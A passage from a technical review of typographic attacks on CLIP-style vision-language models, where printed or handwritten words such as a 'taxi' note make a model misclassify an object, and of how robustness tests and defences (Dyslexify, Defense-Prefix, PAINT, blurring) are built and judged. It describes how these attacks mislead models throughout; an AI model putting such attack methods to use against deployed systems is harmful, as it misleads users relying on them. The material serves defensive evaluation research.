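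The examples found in LAION are good evidence that models have met such corruptions, but the other two results are less informative. LAION-C is difficult partly because the team adjusted its strongest level until either people or a standard vision model could only guess. A larger distance from LAION may also reflect stronger distortion. None of these results measures how much of CLIP's advantage comes from familiarity with the corruptions. Comparing a model trained on web images with the corrupted ones removed to a model trained on the same number of unfiltered images would measure this more directly.

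LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers cut from other images. The rest break it into bent vertical lines, shift horizontal strips and colours, overlay geometric shapes, or change the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. LAION-C applies each distortion at five levels to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, which makes 131,040 altered images.

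Distortions this strong could make the object unidentifiable, and then a low score wouldn't be evidence of a weakness in the model. Li and colleagues checked this by training a large vision model further on distorted ImageNet training images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images with vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, even if the trained model may use cues that people wouldn't.

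The same check would help with CIFAR-10-T, the set of tiny photographs with four printed words, on which a standard classifier scored barely above chance. If accuracy stayed near chance after further training on such images, the text would have destroyed most of what identifies the object. The tester would have to allow for the model learning that the printed word is always wrong, because it could then score 11.1% by guessing among the other nine classes, without recognizing the object.

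On LAION-C, the best models match or beat the best of 19 human participants, depending on the distortion. The distortions will become familiar to models if developers train on them, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to. Typographic test sets have the same problem because their generation scripts are public, and PAINT and Defense-Prefix already train on images those scripts produce.

### Shape against texture

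Texture tests began with images whose shape and texture conflict, much as a clock conflicts with the word "taxi". In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, tend to classify by texture, while people go by shape. They made cue-conflict images with neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One image has the outline of an aeroplane and the texture of clocks, and they counted the answer "clock" as a choice of texture over shape.

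Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that these images don't isolate texture. The supposed texture of a clock includes its colours and pieces of its outline, so a model that answers "clock" may have recognised a dial. The texture also fills the background, so it takes up much more of the picture than the shape does. The comparison with people has a problem too, because participants answered by clicking icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

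A conflict test also can't show how much a model's accuracy depends on each cue. A model that recognises objects equally well from shape alone or texture alone would lose little accuracy if either cue disappeared, but when the two disagreed, its predictions might always follow the more conspicuous one. CLIP's use of text may be similar. Hufe and colleagues' blurring test showed that CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 photographs hardly depends on text, yet text often overrides the object when the two conflict.

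Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured what share of its original accuracy each model kept. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts, such as a head or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people took the same test with class names instead of icons on the buttons.

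| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture is removed, but nearly three quarters when local shape is removed. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. With modern training, a ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy when local shape is removed, so this weakness isn't fixed by the architecture.

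But the shuffling removed more shape than the smoothing removed texture. The team scored how much of each cue remained in 800 photographs. Smoothing left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score, while shuffling in a six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape score. If accuracy fell in proportion to how much of a cue was lost, the basic ResNet-50 would depend on local shape about twice as much as on texture, instead of the three or four times that the raw drops in accuracy suggest. This correction is rough because the two scores measure different things and accuracy may not fall in proportion.

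Suppressing a cue also has side effects. Shuffling creates straight seams between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the seams alone may affect models. A tester could check this by drawing similar seams on the photograph without moving the pieces. Burgert and colleagues also mention that some of the gain from modern training may come from exposure to similar images, since some modern training methods cut out or mix parts of images.

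The test photographs were mostly those that a standard ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. That selection should favour ResNet-50, so it doesn't explain why the basic version does so badly on shuffled images. The results also varied with the type of image. Models trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates often have no distinctive outline, and many of the medical models relied more on colour.

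### Swapped backgrounds

Birds often appear against the sky and fish under water, so a classifier can use the background as a clue. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied this with ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They used an algorithm to cut the object out of each photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. They made each background by covering the original object with tiles copied from its surroundings.

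Putting a fish on a random background and comparing the result with the original photograph would exaggerate the role of the background, because editing can introduce other defects. The cut-out may have a rough edge or be missing a fin, its lighting may not match the new scene, and the background's tiling may be visible. The team therefore made a control version in which the new background comes from another photograph of the same class. A fish pasted into a second fish photograph has the same kinds of defects, but the background still fits a fish. The difference in accuracy between the same-class and random-class versions is called the background gap.

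Pasting the fish back into its own photograph wouldn't work as a control, because it would fit exactly and leave no visible seam. The table gives results for three networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset.

| Network | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Drop from original to random | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 34.9 points | 13.6 points |
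| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 27.8 points | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 points | 6.0 points |

ResNet-50 loses 13.9 of the 19.9 points even when the background is of the right class, which leaves 6.0 points for the effect of the background's class. Without this control, a tester would have overestimated that effect by a factor of more than three. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but the background's class affects EfficientNet-B0's accuracy about twice as much.

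Cutting and pasting accounts for only part of the 13.9 points. A background from the same class can still be wrong for the particular object, as when a goldfish from a bowl ends up on a coral reef. The model may have used the closer match between object and background in the original photograph, and the background gap doesn't measure that. The gap may also include the effect of visible remnants of the removed object. If a removed dog's tail sticks out from under the tiles, it supports the right answer in the same-class version and usually a wrong one in the random version.

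The random draw also makes the gap slightly too small, because one background in nine comes from the object's own class if all nine classes are equally likely. If every background came from another class, ResNet-50's gap would be about 6.0 × 9/8, or 6.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects could be misclassified as the background's class if they searched for the most harmful background. This is a worst-case figure and doesn't show the effect of a typical new background. Models that the team trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This is better evidence that backgrounds carry information.

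Researchers still use supposedly neutral backgrounds as controls. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of how recognition declines with semantic distance, places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and noise backgrounds. The noise, like a typical natural photograph, varies strongly at large scales and weakly at fine ones. A tester can compare results across the three backgrounds to see whether the choice of background matters. But the cut-out has a sharp edge on all three, so this comparison can't isolate the edge's effect.

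### Deleted pixels

To find out which part of a photograph a model uses, researchers often remove a region and see whether the prediction changes. Every pixel needs a value, so they usually fill the region with black or grey. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the black areas can determine the prediction. A ResNet-50 that had correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" after the team blacked out different sets of small squares.

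This also happened across the dataset. When the team blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Missing information alone doesn't obviously explain why the errors would favor those classes. Many predictions also changed when the team removed the least important regions first, so losing the object can't be the whole explanation.

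The team measured this piling-up with entropy, which is high when answers are spread evenly over many classes and low when they are concentrated in a few. If pₖ is the share of answers that go to class *k*, then

entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With 1,000 equally common answers, the entropy is about 10 bits. If half of all answers were "crossword puzzle" and the rest were spread evenly over the other classes, it would be about 6 bits. Testers can calculate entropy for any control image, including the blank patches in typographic tests. A fall in entropy would suggest that the control is pushing the model towards particular classes.

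Testers can remove part of an image from a vision transformer's input without blacking it out. The model divides the image into squares and turns each one into a token, a vector that also encodes the square's position, so testers can delete the tokens for a region. When they did this with a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed spread over the classes and often didn't change even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original. By contrast, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the image once a quarter of it was blacked out.

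This comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal. The team also retrained both models on images with half of the squares removed. ResNet-50 then changed its answers much less often, while the transformer behaved about as before. Much of ResNet-50's problem therefore seems to come from its not being used to black squares. But retraining produces a different model, so this result can't show which regions the original model used.

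The bias also makes tools that explain a model's answers less reliable. LIME switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region's importance. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours for the removed regions. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important with one colour agreed with those for another colour hardly more than random choices would. The usual check, which is to delete the top regions and see whether the answer changes, didn't help either, because deleting random regions changed ResNet-50's answers about as often.

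Deleting tokens could also measure how much harm printed text does by covering part of the object. The tester would remove the tokens for the squares of the clean photograph that the text would touch, and so would not need to choose a colour for a blank patch. This would overstate the harm from covering, because the text fills only part of the squares it touches. CLIP's ViT-B/32, for example, divides a 224-pixel image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A word 120 pixels wide and 30 pixels high covers about 7% of the image, but depending on its position it touches between 4 and 10 squares, or 8–20% of the image. Models with smaller squares would give a closer estimate.

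### Applying the checks to printed text

The simplest rule for text overlays is to process the clean and altered images identically. Both go through the drawing step, with an empty string for the clean image, and both are saved in the same lossless format. The difference in accuracy between the original files and the processed clean images is then the effect of the processing alone.

If the files have to be JPEGs, using the same quality setting for the images with and without text doesn't make the compression damage equal. Compression leaves faint ripples around the edges of sharp letters, and these can spread onto parts of the object that the text doesn't cover. A tester can save a few hundred pairs as both PNGs and JPEGs and compare the accuracy drops. If accuracy drops 25 points with PNGs and 26 with JPEGs, compression isn't an important cause of the drop.

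Identical processing can't remove the side effects of the text itself. To control for them, the tester needs an alteration that leaves the tested factor unchanged, as the same-class background does. Photographs that already contain writing allow a close equivalent. If a bottle's label has the word "beer" on it, the script can paint over the word on two copies of the photograph, then print "beer" on one and "taxi" in the same place on the other, using its own font. Both copies then have a repainted label and new lettering, so they differ mainly in the word.

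Test sets made with an image-editing model need such a control most, because the model may redraw parts of the photograph far from the text. The designer can ask it to add a blank sign in one version and the same sign with a wrong class name in another. Since the unintended changes may differ with each edit, it is better to generate several versions of each kind and compare their averages, or to add the blank sign first and then print the word on it with a script. The second method leaves everything outside the lettering unchanged.

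## Do probes and defences respond to text, or to the way it was added?

Researchers also use altered images to find out where in a model printed words take effect, and to build defences. Both uses can go wrong if the script that adds the text leaves a construction artefact, a regularity such as a fixed font or position. A method that has learned to detect outlined Courier will do well on every test made with the same script, but may fail on a street sign. Dyslexify, the defence that switches off some of CLIP's attention heads, is a useful case because its paper reports several results that bear on this problem.

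### What the probes found

A vision transformer has a token for each square of the image, plus a class token that stands for no particular part of the image. In every layer, attention heads copy information from the squares into the class token. The final class token becomes CLIP's image vector, so the word "taxi" can change CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the class token.

In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, the first version of the Dyslexify paper, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested where in the network information about objects and printed words appears. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. After each layer, one probe classified the pictured object and another the printed word, both using the same 100 class names. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer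 to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the first half of the network, then rose abruptly, and was above 99% at the last layer in every model.

A construction artefact can't easily explain that 99%. The script draws the font, position and word at random, so the font and position reveal almost nothing about the word. Word length is a clue, but many of the 100 names share a length. The probe must therefore be using the letters or the overall shape of the words. It may still depend on printed type, and running it on handwritten versions of the same names would show how much. A probe also can't show that CLIP uses the information the probe finds.

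### The Typographic Attention Score

Because only attention can carry information from the squares to the class token, Hufe and colleagues went on to look for the heads responsible. For the class token, each head divides a total weight of 1 between the token itself and the squares. The Typographic Attention Score is the share of the squares' weight that goes to squares with text. If A(t) is the weight on square *t*, then

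T = average over images of [sum of A(t) over squares with text ÷ sum of A(t) over all squares]

If a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to squares with text and 0.2 to the rest, its score for that image is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

The team printed text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs from Unsplash and calculated the score on them. In the smallest model, ViT-B, the average head scored 0.27 and a few heads scored about three times as much. All the high-scoring heads were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve only after the layers that contain them.

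The team switched off a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They started with the highest-scoring heads, and in the first version they stopped at the first head that brought the total accuracy loss on clean ImageNet-100 images to one percentage point. The later version can skip up to ten heads before it stops, and it switches off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model.

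### When the text is always at the bottom

Since all the text was at the bottom centre, a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also get a high score. This is plausible, because photographs usually have the ground at the bottom and the sky at the top, and a head could specialise in either. The region that counted as text was also large, so a head that spread its attention evenly would have scored 0.214, which corresponds to 42 of the 196 squares in a ViT-B/16, or three full rows.

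Two invented heads illustrate the problem:

| Head | Text at the bottom: attention to the bottom | No text: attention to the bottom | Text at the top: attention to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the bottom | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Favours text | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

Both heads have a Typographic Attention Score of 0.80. The middle column would distinguish them, and it only requires running the same photographs without the text and subtracting the result.

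The limit on clean accuracy doesn't rule out this confound. If a head attends to the bottom of every picture and contributes little, switching it off barely changes clean accuracy, which stays within the limit.

Accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo is a better check, because that set has its words at random positions. In the first version, switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy there by 13 to 20 points, which would be hard to explain if the heads only favoured the bottom of the image. But this tests the heads as a group, and a few real text heads could account for the whole gain. Results from the largest model suggest that many of the others contributed nothing to it. The first version switched off 59 of that model's heads and reached 77.4% on attacked images, while the later version switched off 26 and reached 78.6%. The first version therefore switched off at least 33 more heads than it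 needed to.

The team also manipulated the attention of the chosen heads directly. They fixed the weight on the class token at α and scaled the weights on the squares to add up to 1 − α. With α at 0.9, the head in the earlier example would give 0.075 to the text and 0.025 to the rest of the picture. CLIP became less likely to answer with the attack word as α rose, and more likely as it fell. The images again had text at random positions, so this is good evidence that the heads carry information about the word to the class token. However, the test covers the heads only as a group, and the scaling affects all squares, not just those with text. A stricter test would remove attention from the text squares in one head at a time, and compare the effect with removing it from the same number of other squares.

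### Why 0.887 is better evidence than 1.0

In an appendix to the paper, Hufe and colleagues examined the single head with the highest score in ViT-B. They measured its total attention to all the squares and used that number to guess whether an image came from ImageNet-100 or from its text-added version. The position confound doesn't apply, because the measure covers the whole image and the words are at random positions. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of images.

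They compared the two with ROC-AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. Each threshold on the score correctly flags some share of the altered images and wrongly flags some share of the clean ones. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

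The linear classifier scored 1.0 and the attention head 0.887. Yet many of the original photographs contain natural text, and the classifier labelled many of these "non-typographic". The head's readings on clean images fell into a low cluster and a high cluster. The team found watermarks, copyright tags and other incidental text in the high-cluster images.

So the head's apparent mistakes were often correct detections of text. The test asks whether the script altered an image, which is not the same as whether the image contains text. A perfect text detector would fail this test to a predictable degree. Suppose a share *q* of the clean images contain text and the detector scores them just like the altered ones. It then ranks an altered image above a text-free one every time, and above a clean image with text half of the time:

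AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2

An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a *q* of about 23%. That seems high for a set of mostly animal photographs, so the head probably makes some real mistakes too. Text-recognition software could estimate the true value of *q*.

By the same argument, a classifier that scores 1.0 on a set with some natural text can't be responding only to whether text is present. It may have learned the script's fonts and outlines, or it may respond to large letters, since most watermarks are small. Training also discouraged it from detecting all text, because the photographs with watermarks were labelled "clean". The team only selected the attention head from 144 and didn't fit its attention to the two sets, which leaves much less room for learning the script's quirks.

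A low score doesn't by itself count in the head's favour, because a head that responded to any busy pattern would also score below 1.0. But that head would get images of things like fences and zebras wrong, so the useful evidence is the content of the images this head got wrong. That content was inspected only informally. The evidence would be stronger if someone who didn't know the head's readings had marked which clean images contain text, and the team had then compared the two clusters.

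### Do the chosen heads also respond to photographed text?

Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using text that software had added to images, so photographs of real notes and tags are a good test of whether the heads depend on that software. The table shows how many points of accuracy the first version gained on three sets of such photographs, with Hufe and colleagues' own software-printed set for comparison.

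| Model | RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | Disentangling (180) | PAINT's photographs (110) | ImageNet-100-Typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8.5 | 32.8 | 6.4 | 19.6 |
| ViT-L | 6.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| ViT-H | 11.6 | 27.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| ViT-g | 10.0 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| ViT-bigG | 11.5 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 |

Every model gained on every set. The gains averaged 14.7 points on the photographed sets and 16.9 on the printed one, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on software fonts or sharp outlines. The individual figures are much less certain, since a gain of 6.4 points on PAINT's photographs corresponds to only seven images.

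The later version also reports a test of Dyslexify on skin-lesion photographs, using a CLIP model adapted to them. On a set for recognising melanoma, printed labels lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it to 81.4%. The text was again synthetic, but the pictures look nothing like those used to choose the heads.

Another of the medical sets, HAM10k, shows why a gain on attacked images isn't enough. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the attacked photographs by 4.9 points, but it also raised accuracy on the clean ones by 4.5. To find the part of a gain that is specific to the added text, a tester can subtract the gain on clean images:

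text-specific gain = gain on attacked images − gain on clean images

This difference equals the amount by which the accuracy drop shrinks. It is 19.0 points for melanoma but only 0.4 for HAM10k, where the defence slightly improved the model's performance on the task in general but barely helped it ignore the label. The subtraction can understate the defence's benefit if the clean photographs also contain distracting text.

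### Defense-Prefix and what it learned

Defense-Prefix adds a learned token before the class names and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The embedding of a dog picture with a "mouse" tag lies close to that of "a photo of a mouse", and is meant to lie further from that of "a photo of a [prefix] mouse".

The training uses pairs of clean and attacked images, and minimises

loss = defence loss + 3 × identity loss

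The defence loss is high when CLIP, using the prefixed names, gives a low probability to the true class of an attacked image. The identity loss is high when the prefix changes CLIP's predictions on clean images. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on ten clean datasets was 55.4% instead of 60.9%.

Azuma and Matsui also trained a prefix with the identity loss alone, which serves as a placebo because it uses no attacked images. It gained 0.6 points over plain CLIP on synthetic attacks, compared with 9.6 for the full method, and 4.3 points on photographed attacks, compared with 17.7. Up to a quarter of the full method's improvement on photographs may therefore not come from learning to resist text, although some of the placebo's gain could be chance, since two of the three photographed sets have fewer than 200 images.

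Their comparison with PAINT, which trains the image encoder itself, gives clearer evidence that a defence can fit the way text was added. Both defences used ImageNet-100 images attacked with the same style of text.

| | Clean images | Synthetic attacks | Photographed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

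PAINT gained 15.3 points on synthetic attacks but only 8.2 on photographed ones, while Defense-Prefix gained more on photographed attacks. PAINT can adjust millions of weights that process the pixels, so it has many ways to learn what the script's lettering looks like. Defense-Prefix can adjust only one vector on the text side, which leaves CLIP's image processing unchanged. As Azuma and Matsui suggest, this is probably why it depends less on how the text in the image looks.

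Defense-Prefix's gain on clean ImageNet-100 images probably arises because a single vector can still learn something about its training classes. Hufe and colleagues reported a gain of 1.76 points for ViT-L in the first version of the Dyslexify paper, but Liu and colleagues found a loss of 0.2 points for the same architecture in their July 2026 comparison of defences. The gain therefore depends on how the training was done and shouldn't count as a benefit of the defence.

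On photographed attacks against ViT-L, Defense-Prefix was more accurate than the first version of Dyslexify on all three sets, by 0.6, 17.8 and 2.7 points. The later version of Dyslexify switches off 29 heads in this model instead of 13. That raised its accuracy from 61.6% to 71.0% on RTA-100 and from 69.1% to 76.4% on PAINT's photographs, putting it ahead of Defense-Prefix on both. On Disentangling, its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.6%. The ranking of the two defences therefore depends on the set of photographs and on the rule for choosing heads.

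### Blurring the text works better

A much simpler defence is to find the text and blur it. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues tried this on attacked images, using the same blur that had barely changed accuracy on clean images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo and on clean images.

| Model | Clean images | Attacked, no defence | Dyslexify | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
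| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Blurring outperformed Dyslexify on all five models, with the largest gap on ViT-g (79.56% against 68.76%). Blurring has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once, by switching off attention heads. Switching off those heads makes the model worse at reading text when a user wants it to.

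The blur is also a useful control because it makes the letters illegible without restoring the part of the object behind them. For ViT-g, it recovered 32.9 of the 36.5 points lost when the text was added, so covered pixels account for at most about a tenth of the drop. Dyslexify recovered 22.1 points, 10.8 fewer than the blur, which suggests that some information about the word still reaches the class token through heads that Dyslexify leaves on.

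Dyslexify's whole gain of 17 to 22 points depends on the letters being sharp. When it was added to the blur, accuracy changed by between −1.1 and 0.0 points (last column). The objects are still partly hidden after the blur, so this rules out the explanation that switching off the heads helps CLIP to cope with covered objects. Dyslexify may still be responding to sharp strokes in general rather than to words, since the blur removes those strokes too. A test with mirrored or scrambled letters would separate the two explanations.

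The blur's success may partly depend on the script, because text detectors find straight, outlined, horizontal type most easily. The comparison doesn't include faint watermarks, engraved plates or untidy handwriting, which would be a harder test.

### Choosing heads by what they carry

A head can attend to text without passing on anything about it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced Dyslexify's score with one that also takes into account what the head copies from each square. They pick a random direction *u* in the space of the head's output and measure how strongly each square's content points that way. If A(t) is the attention to square *t*, V(t) the strength of its content in direction *u*, and F the strength of the head's total output in that direction, the square's attribution is

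attribution = A(t) × (V(t) − F)

This is how fast the output in direction *u* would grow as the head's raw attention score for that square increased. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between a square with text and a square of sky, with contents of 2 and 0. The output is then 1, and the text square gets an attribution of 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. The sky gets −0.5, which the method sets to zero. If both squares had a content of 1, both attributions would be zero, although half the attention would still go to the text. Dyslexify's score would be 0.5 in both cases.

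The team then averages the attributions over the squares with text (M₁) and over the other squares (M₂). The head's score is M₁ ÷ (M₁ + M₂), averaged over many random directions and images. In the last fifth of the layers, they switch off the heads whose scores stand out from the others in their layer. The procedure needs 1,280 images, no class labels and less than a minute of computing.

The text in these images appears equally often at the top, bottom, left and right borders, so a head that always attends to the bottom will score high on only a quarter of them. But a head that attends more to the borders than to the centre could score high on all of them, because the text is never in the middle.

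Averaging over random directions also weakens the claim that the score identifies lexical content. A square's positive attribution in a random direction is, on average, proportional to the attention it gets times the distance between its content and the head's output. The score is therefore high for heads that copy something distinctive from the text squares, which could be the word or an unusual colour or edge. Subtracting the score for scrambled letters placed at the same borders would fix this.

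The results on attacked images suggest that the chosen heads carry information about the word. The table gives average accuracy over five models. Dyslexify appears twice, once with results from its own paper and once with results from Liu and colleagues' rerun on a smaller sample of images.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT's photographs | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
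| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, own paper | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

IN-100-Text is the most useful column for checking for artefacts, because its neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates look nothing like the text used to choose the heads. Without a defence, the five models average 57.7% on it. Even the rerun Dyslexify, whose score comes from images with text in one fixed place, gains 15 points. For ViT-H, the new method raised accuracy by 22.5 points and reduced the share of answers naming the attack word by 27.4 points, so about 5 points of those errors became other wrong answers. The gain therefore comes from correcting the errors one would expect if the heads carry the word.

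Individual results in the two Dyslexify rows differ much more than the averages do, and in both directions. For ViT-bigG, accuracy on Disentangling was 55.6% in the rerun and 68.3% in the original paper, while for ViT-L it was 68.9% and 60.6%. Clean accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 points, so checking it would not have revealed these shifts. Over the three photographed sets, the new method leads the rerun by 6.8 points and Dyslexify's own results by 4.6, so about a third of its apparent lead depends on which version of Dyslexify is the baseline.

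Liu, Ye and colleagues objected in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) that Dyslexify "does not verify what the attended tokens encode". They train a small network to break each head's output down into separate features, then compare the images that activate each feature. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, but those that activate a feature for a printed word may have nothing in common except the word. The average similarity between the images, which the paper calls the Clarity Score, is therefore low for text features. The score doesn't depend on where a script put the text, so it is a useful check on scores that do.

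The same work adds a switch that turns a head off only when its output is unusually strong. If *s* is the strength of the head's output for an image, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on text-free images, the switch operates when

(s − μ) ÷ σ > θ

where θ is a fixed threshold. Comparing each head with its own behaviour on text-free images is the baseline that the Typographic Attention Score lacks. A head that is always active at the bottom of the picture has a high μ and won't trigger the switch. But anything else that makes the head unusually active will trigger it, so a designer should also try blank notes and unfamiliar kinds of photograph. The text-free images must really be free of text as well, because watermarks would raise μ and σ and make the switch less sensitive.

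### A test for construction artefacts

Designers can adapt the comparison in the Dyslexify appendix to check their altered images before anyone trains a probe or a defence on them. They would train a simple classifier to tell clean images from altered ones, then test it on photographs with natural text.

Both versions of a photograph should go in the training set or both in the test set, or the classifier may recognise the photograph. Clean images with natural text should stay out of the training set, because labelling them "clean" teaches the classifier to ignore natural text, as probably happened with the classifier that scored 1.0. It also helps to keep some attack words for the test, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising a list.

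The classifier then sees several kinds of new image. These invented figures show the share it might call "altered" in two different cases:

| New images | Classifier that detects text | Classifier that detects the script |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs with large natural text | 90% | 8% |
| Photographs without text | 3% | 1% |
| Scrambled letters in the script's fonts and colours | 10% | 85% |

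The natural text, such as shop signs and product labels, should be about as large as the added text, because a classifier that misses a tiny watermark may just be missing small print. The designer should also test text-free photographs run through the text-adding script with an empty string. If the classifier labels many of these as altered, it is detecting traces of resizing or compression.

A variation on the test detects changes outside the text region, and is most useful for sets made with an image-editing model. The designer covers the text region with a grey box, puts the same box on the clean version, and trains a new classifier to tell the two versions apart. If the editing changed only the covered region, the classifier's AUC on new images should be close to 0.5. An AUC of 0.9 means the editing changed something else in the picture. An AUC near 0.5 is less conclusive, because a more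 powerful classifier might still find a difference.

If the first classifier detects the script, generating more images with the same script probably won't help. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on probes, more data of the same kind stopped helping after a point, while new kinds of data kept helping. For typographic tests, that means adding handwriting, signs, labels and other layouts, and keeping at least one of these kinds out of training for use as the test.

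## Do synthetic attacks stand in for photographed ones?

An attacker in the physical world would write on paper or put up a sign. Most typographic test sets instead use words that a script adds to the image, because photographs take far longer to make. SCAM, the dataset that contains the clock with the "taxi" note, provides the best evidence on whether the added words are a fair substitute, because it shows the same scenes with handwriting, with script-added words, and with neither.

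### The photographed test sets

To test PAINT, Ilharco and colleagues asked annotators to write the name of one object on a sticky note, stick it on a different object (a mug labelled "desk", for instance) and take a picture, which gave 110 photographs. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) used 180 photographs of 20 objects with eight attack words. That is nine photographs per object, so one of the nine may show the object without an attack word, which would slightly inflate accuracy on this set. Azuma and Matsui count only 171 images and 19 categories in the same set, also nine per category.

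For RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui took 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object, each bearing a tag that named a different kind from the 100. They photographed the objects from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away with one model of phone, and chose the tag colour, pen colour and lettering style at random beforehand. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues described RTA-100 as a mixture of synthetic and real images, partly taken from older datasets, but this contradicts Azuma and Matsui's account.

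| Set | Photographs | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT's photographs | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

A low score on PAINT's photographs or RTA-100 is hard to interpret because neither set has a matching clean picture of each scene. The tag may have caused the model to fail, or the model may not have recognised the object even without the tag.

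### How SCAM was made

Nine people took SCAM's photographs with nine different phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Westerhoff and colleagues padded the photographs to a square, shrank them to 512 by 512 pixels, and made two altered copies of each. In NoSCAM, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In SynthSCAM, they printed the same word on the painted note in the font Roboto, in the colour of the original ink.

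The variety of objects is a strength. Of the 660 object names, 437 occur only once, so no single object can dominate the result. The published list of attack words contains some mistakes, including "curtaxin", "mountaxin" and "staxirs", as if someone had replaced "tai" with "taxi" throughout. If the benchmark uses the same list, a model that reads a handwritten "mountain" has to match it to "mountaxin". This would affect only a few images.

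### Results for 99 CLIP-type models

The team tested 99 models that compare images with text as CLIP does, including some SigLIP models. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the attack word. Average accuracy was 26 points lower than on NoSCAM when the attack word was handwritten, and 36 points lower when it was printed.

Twelve of the 99 models lower these averages. They were trained on comparatively little data, score below 90% on NoSCAM and lose almost no accuracy under either attack. Without them, the average drops are 29.7 points with handwriting and 41.5 with print. The averages also depend on which models were available, since some of the 99 are nearly identical, such as two versions of one model saved an epoch apart.

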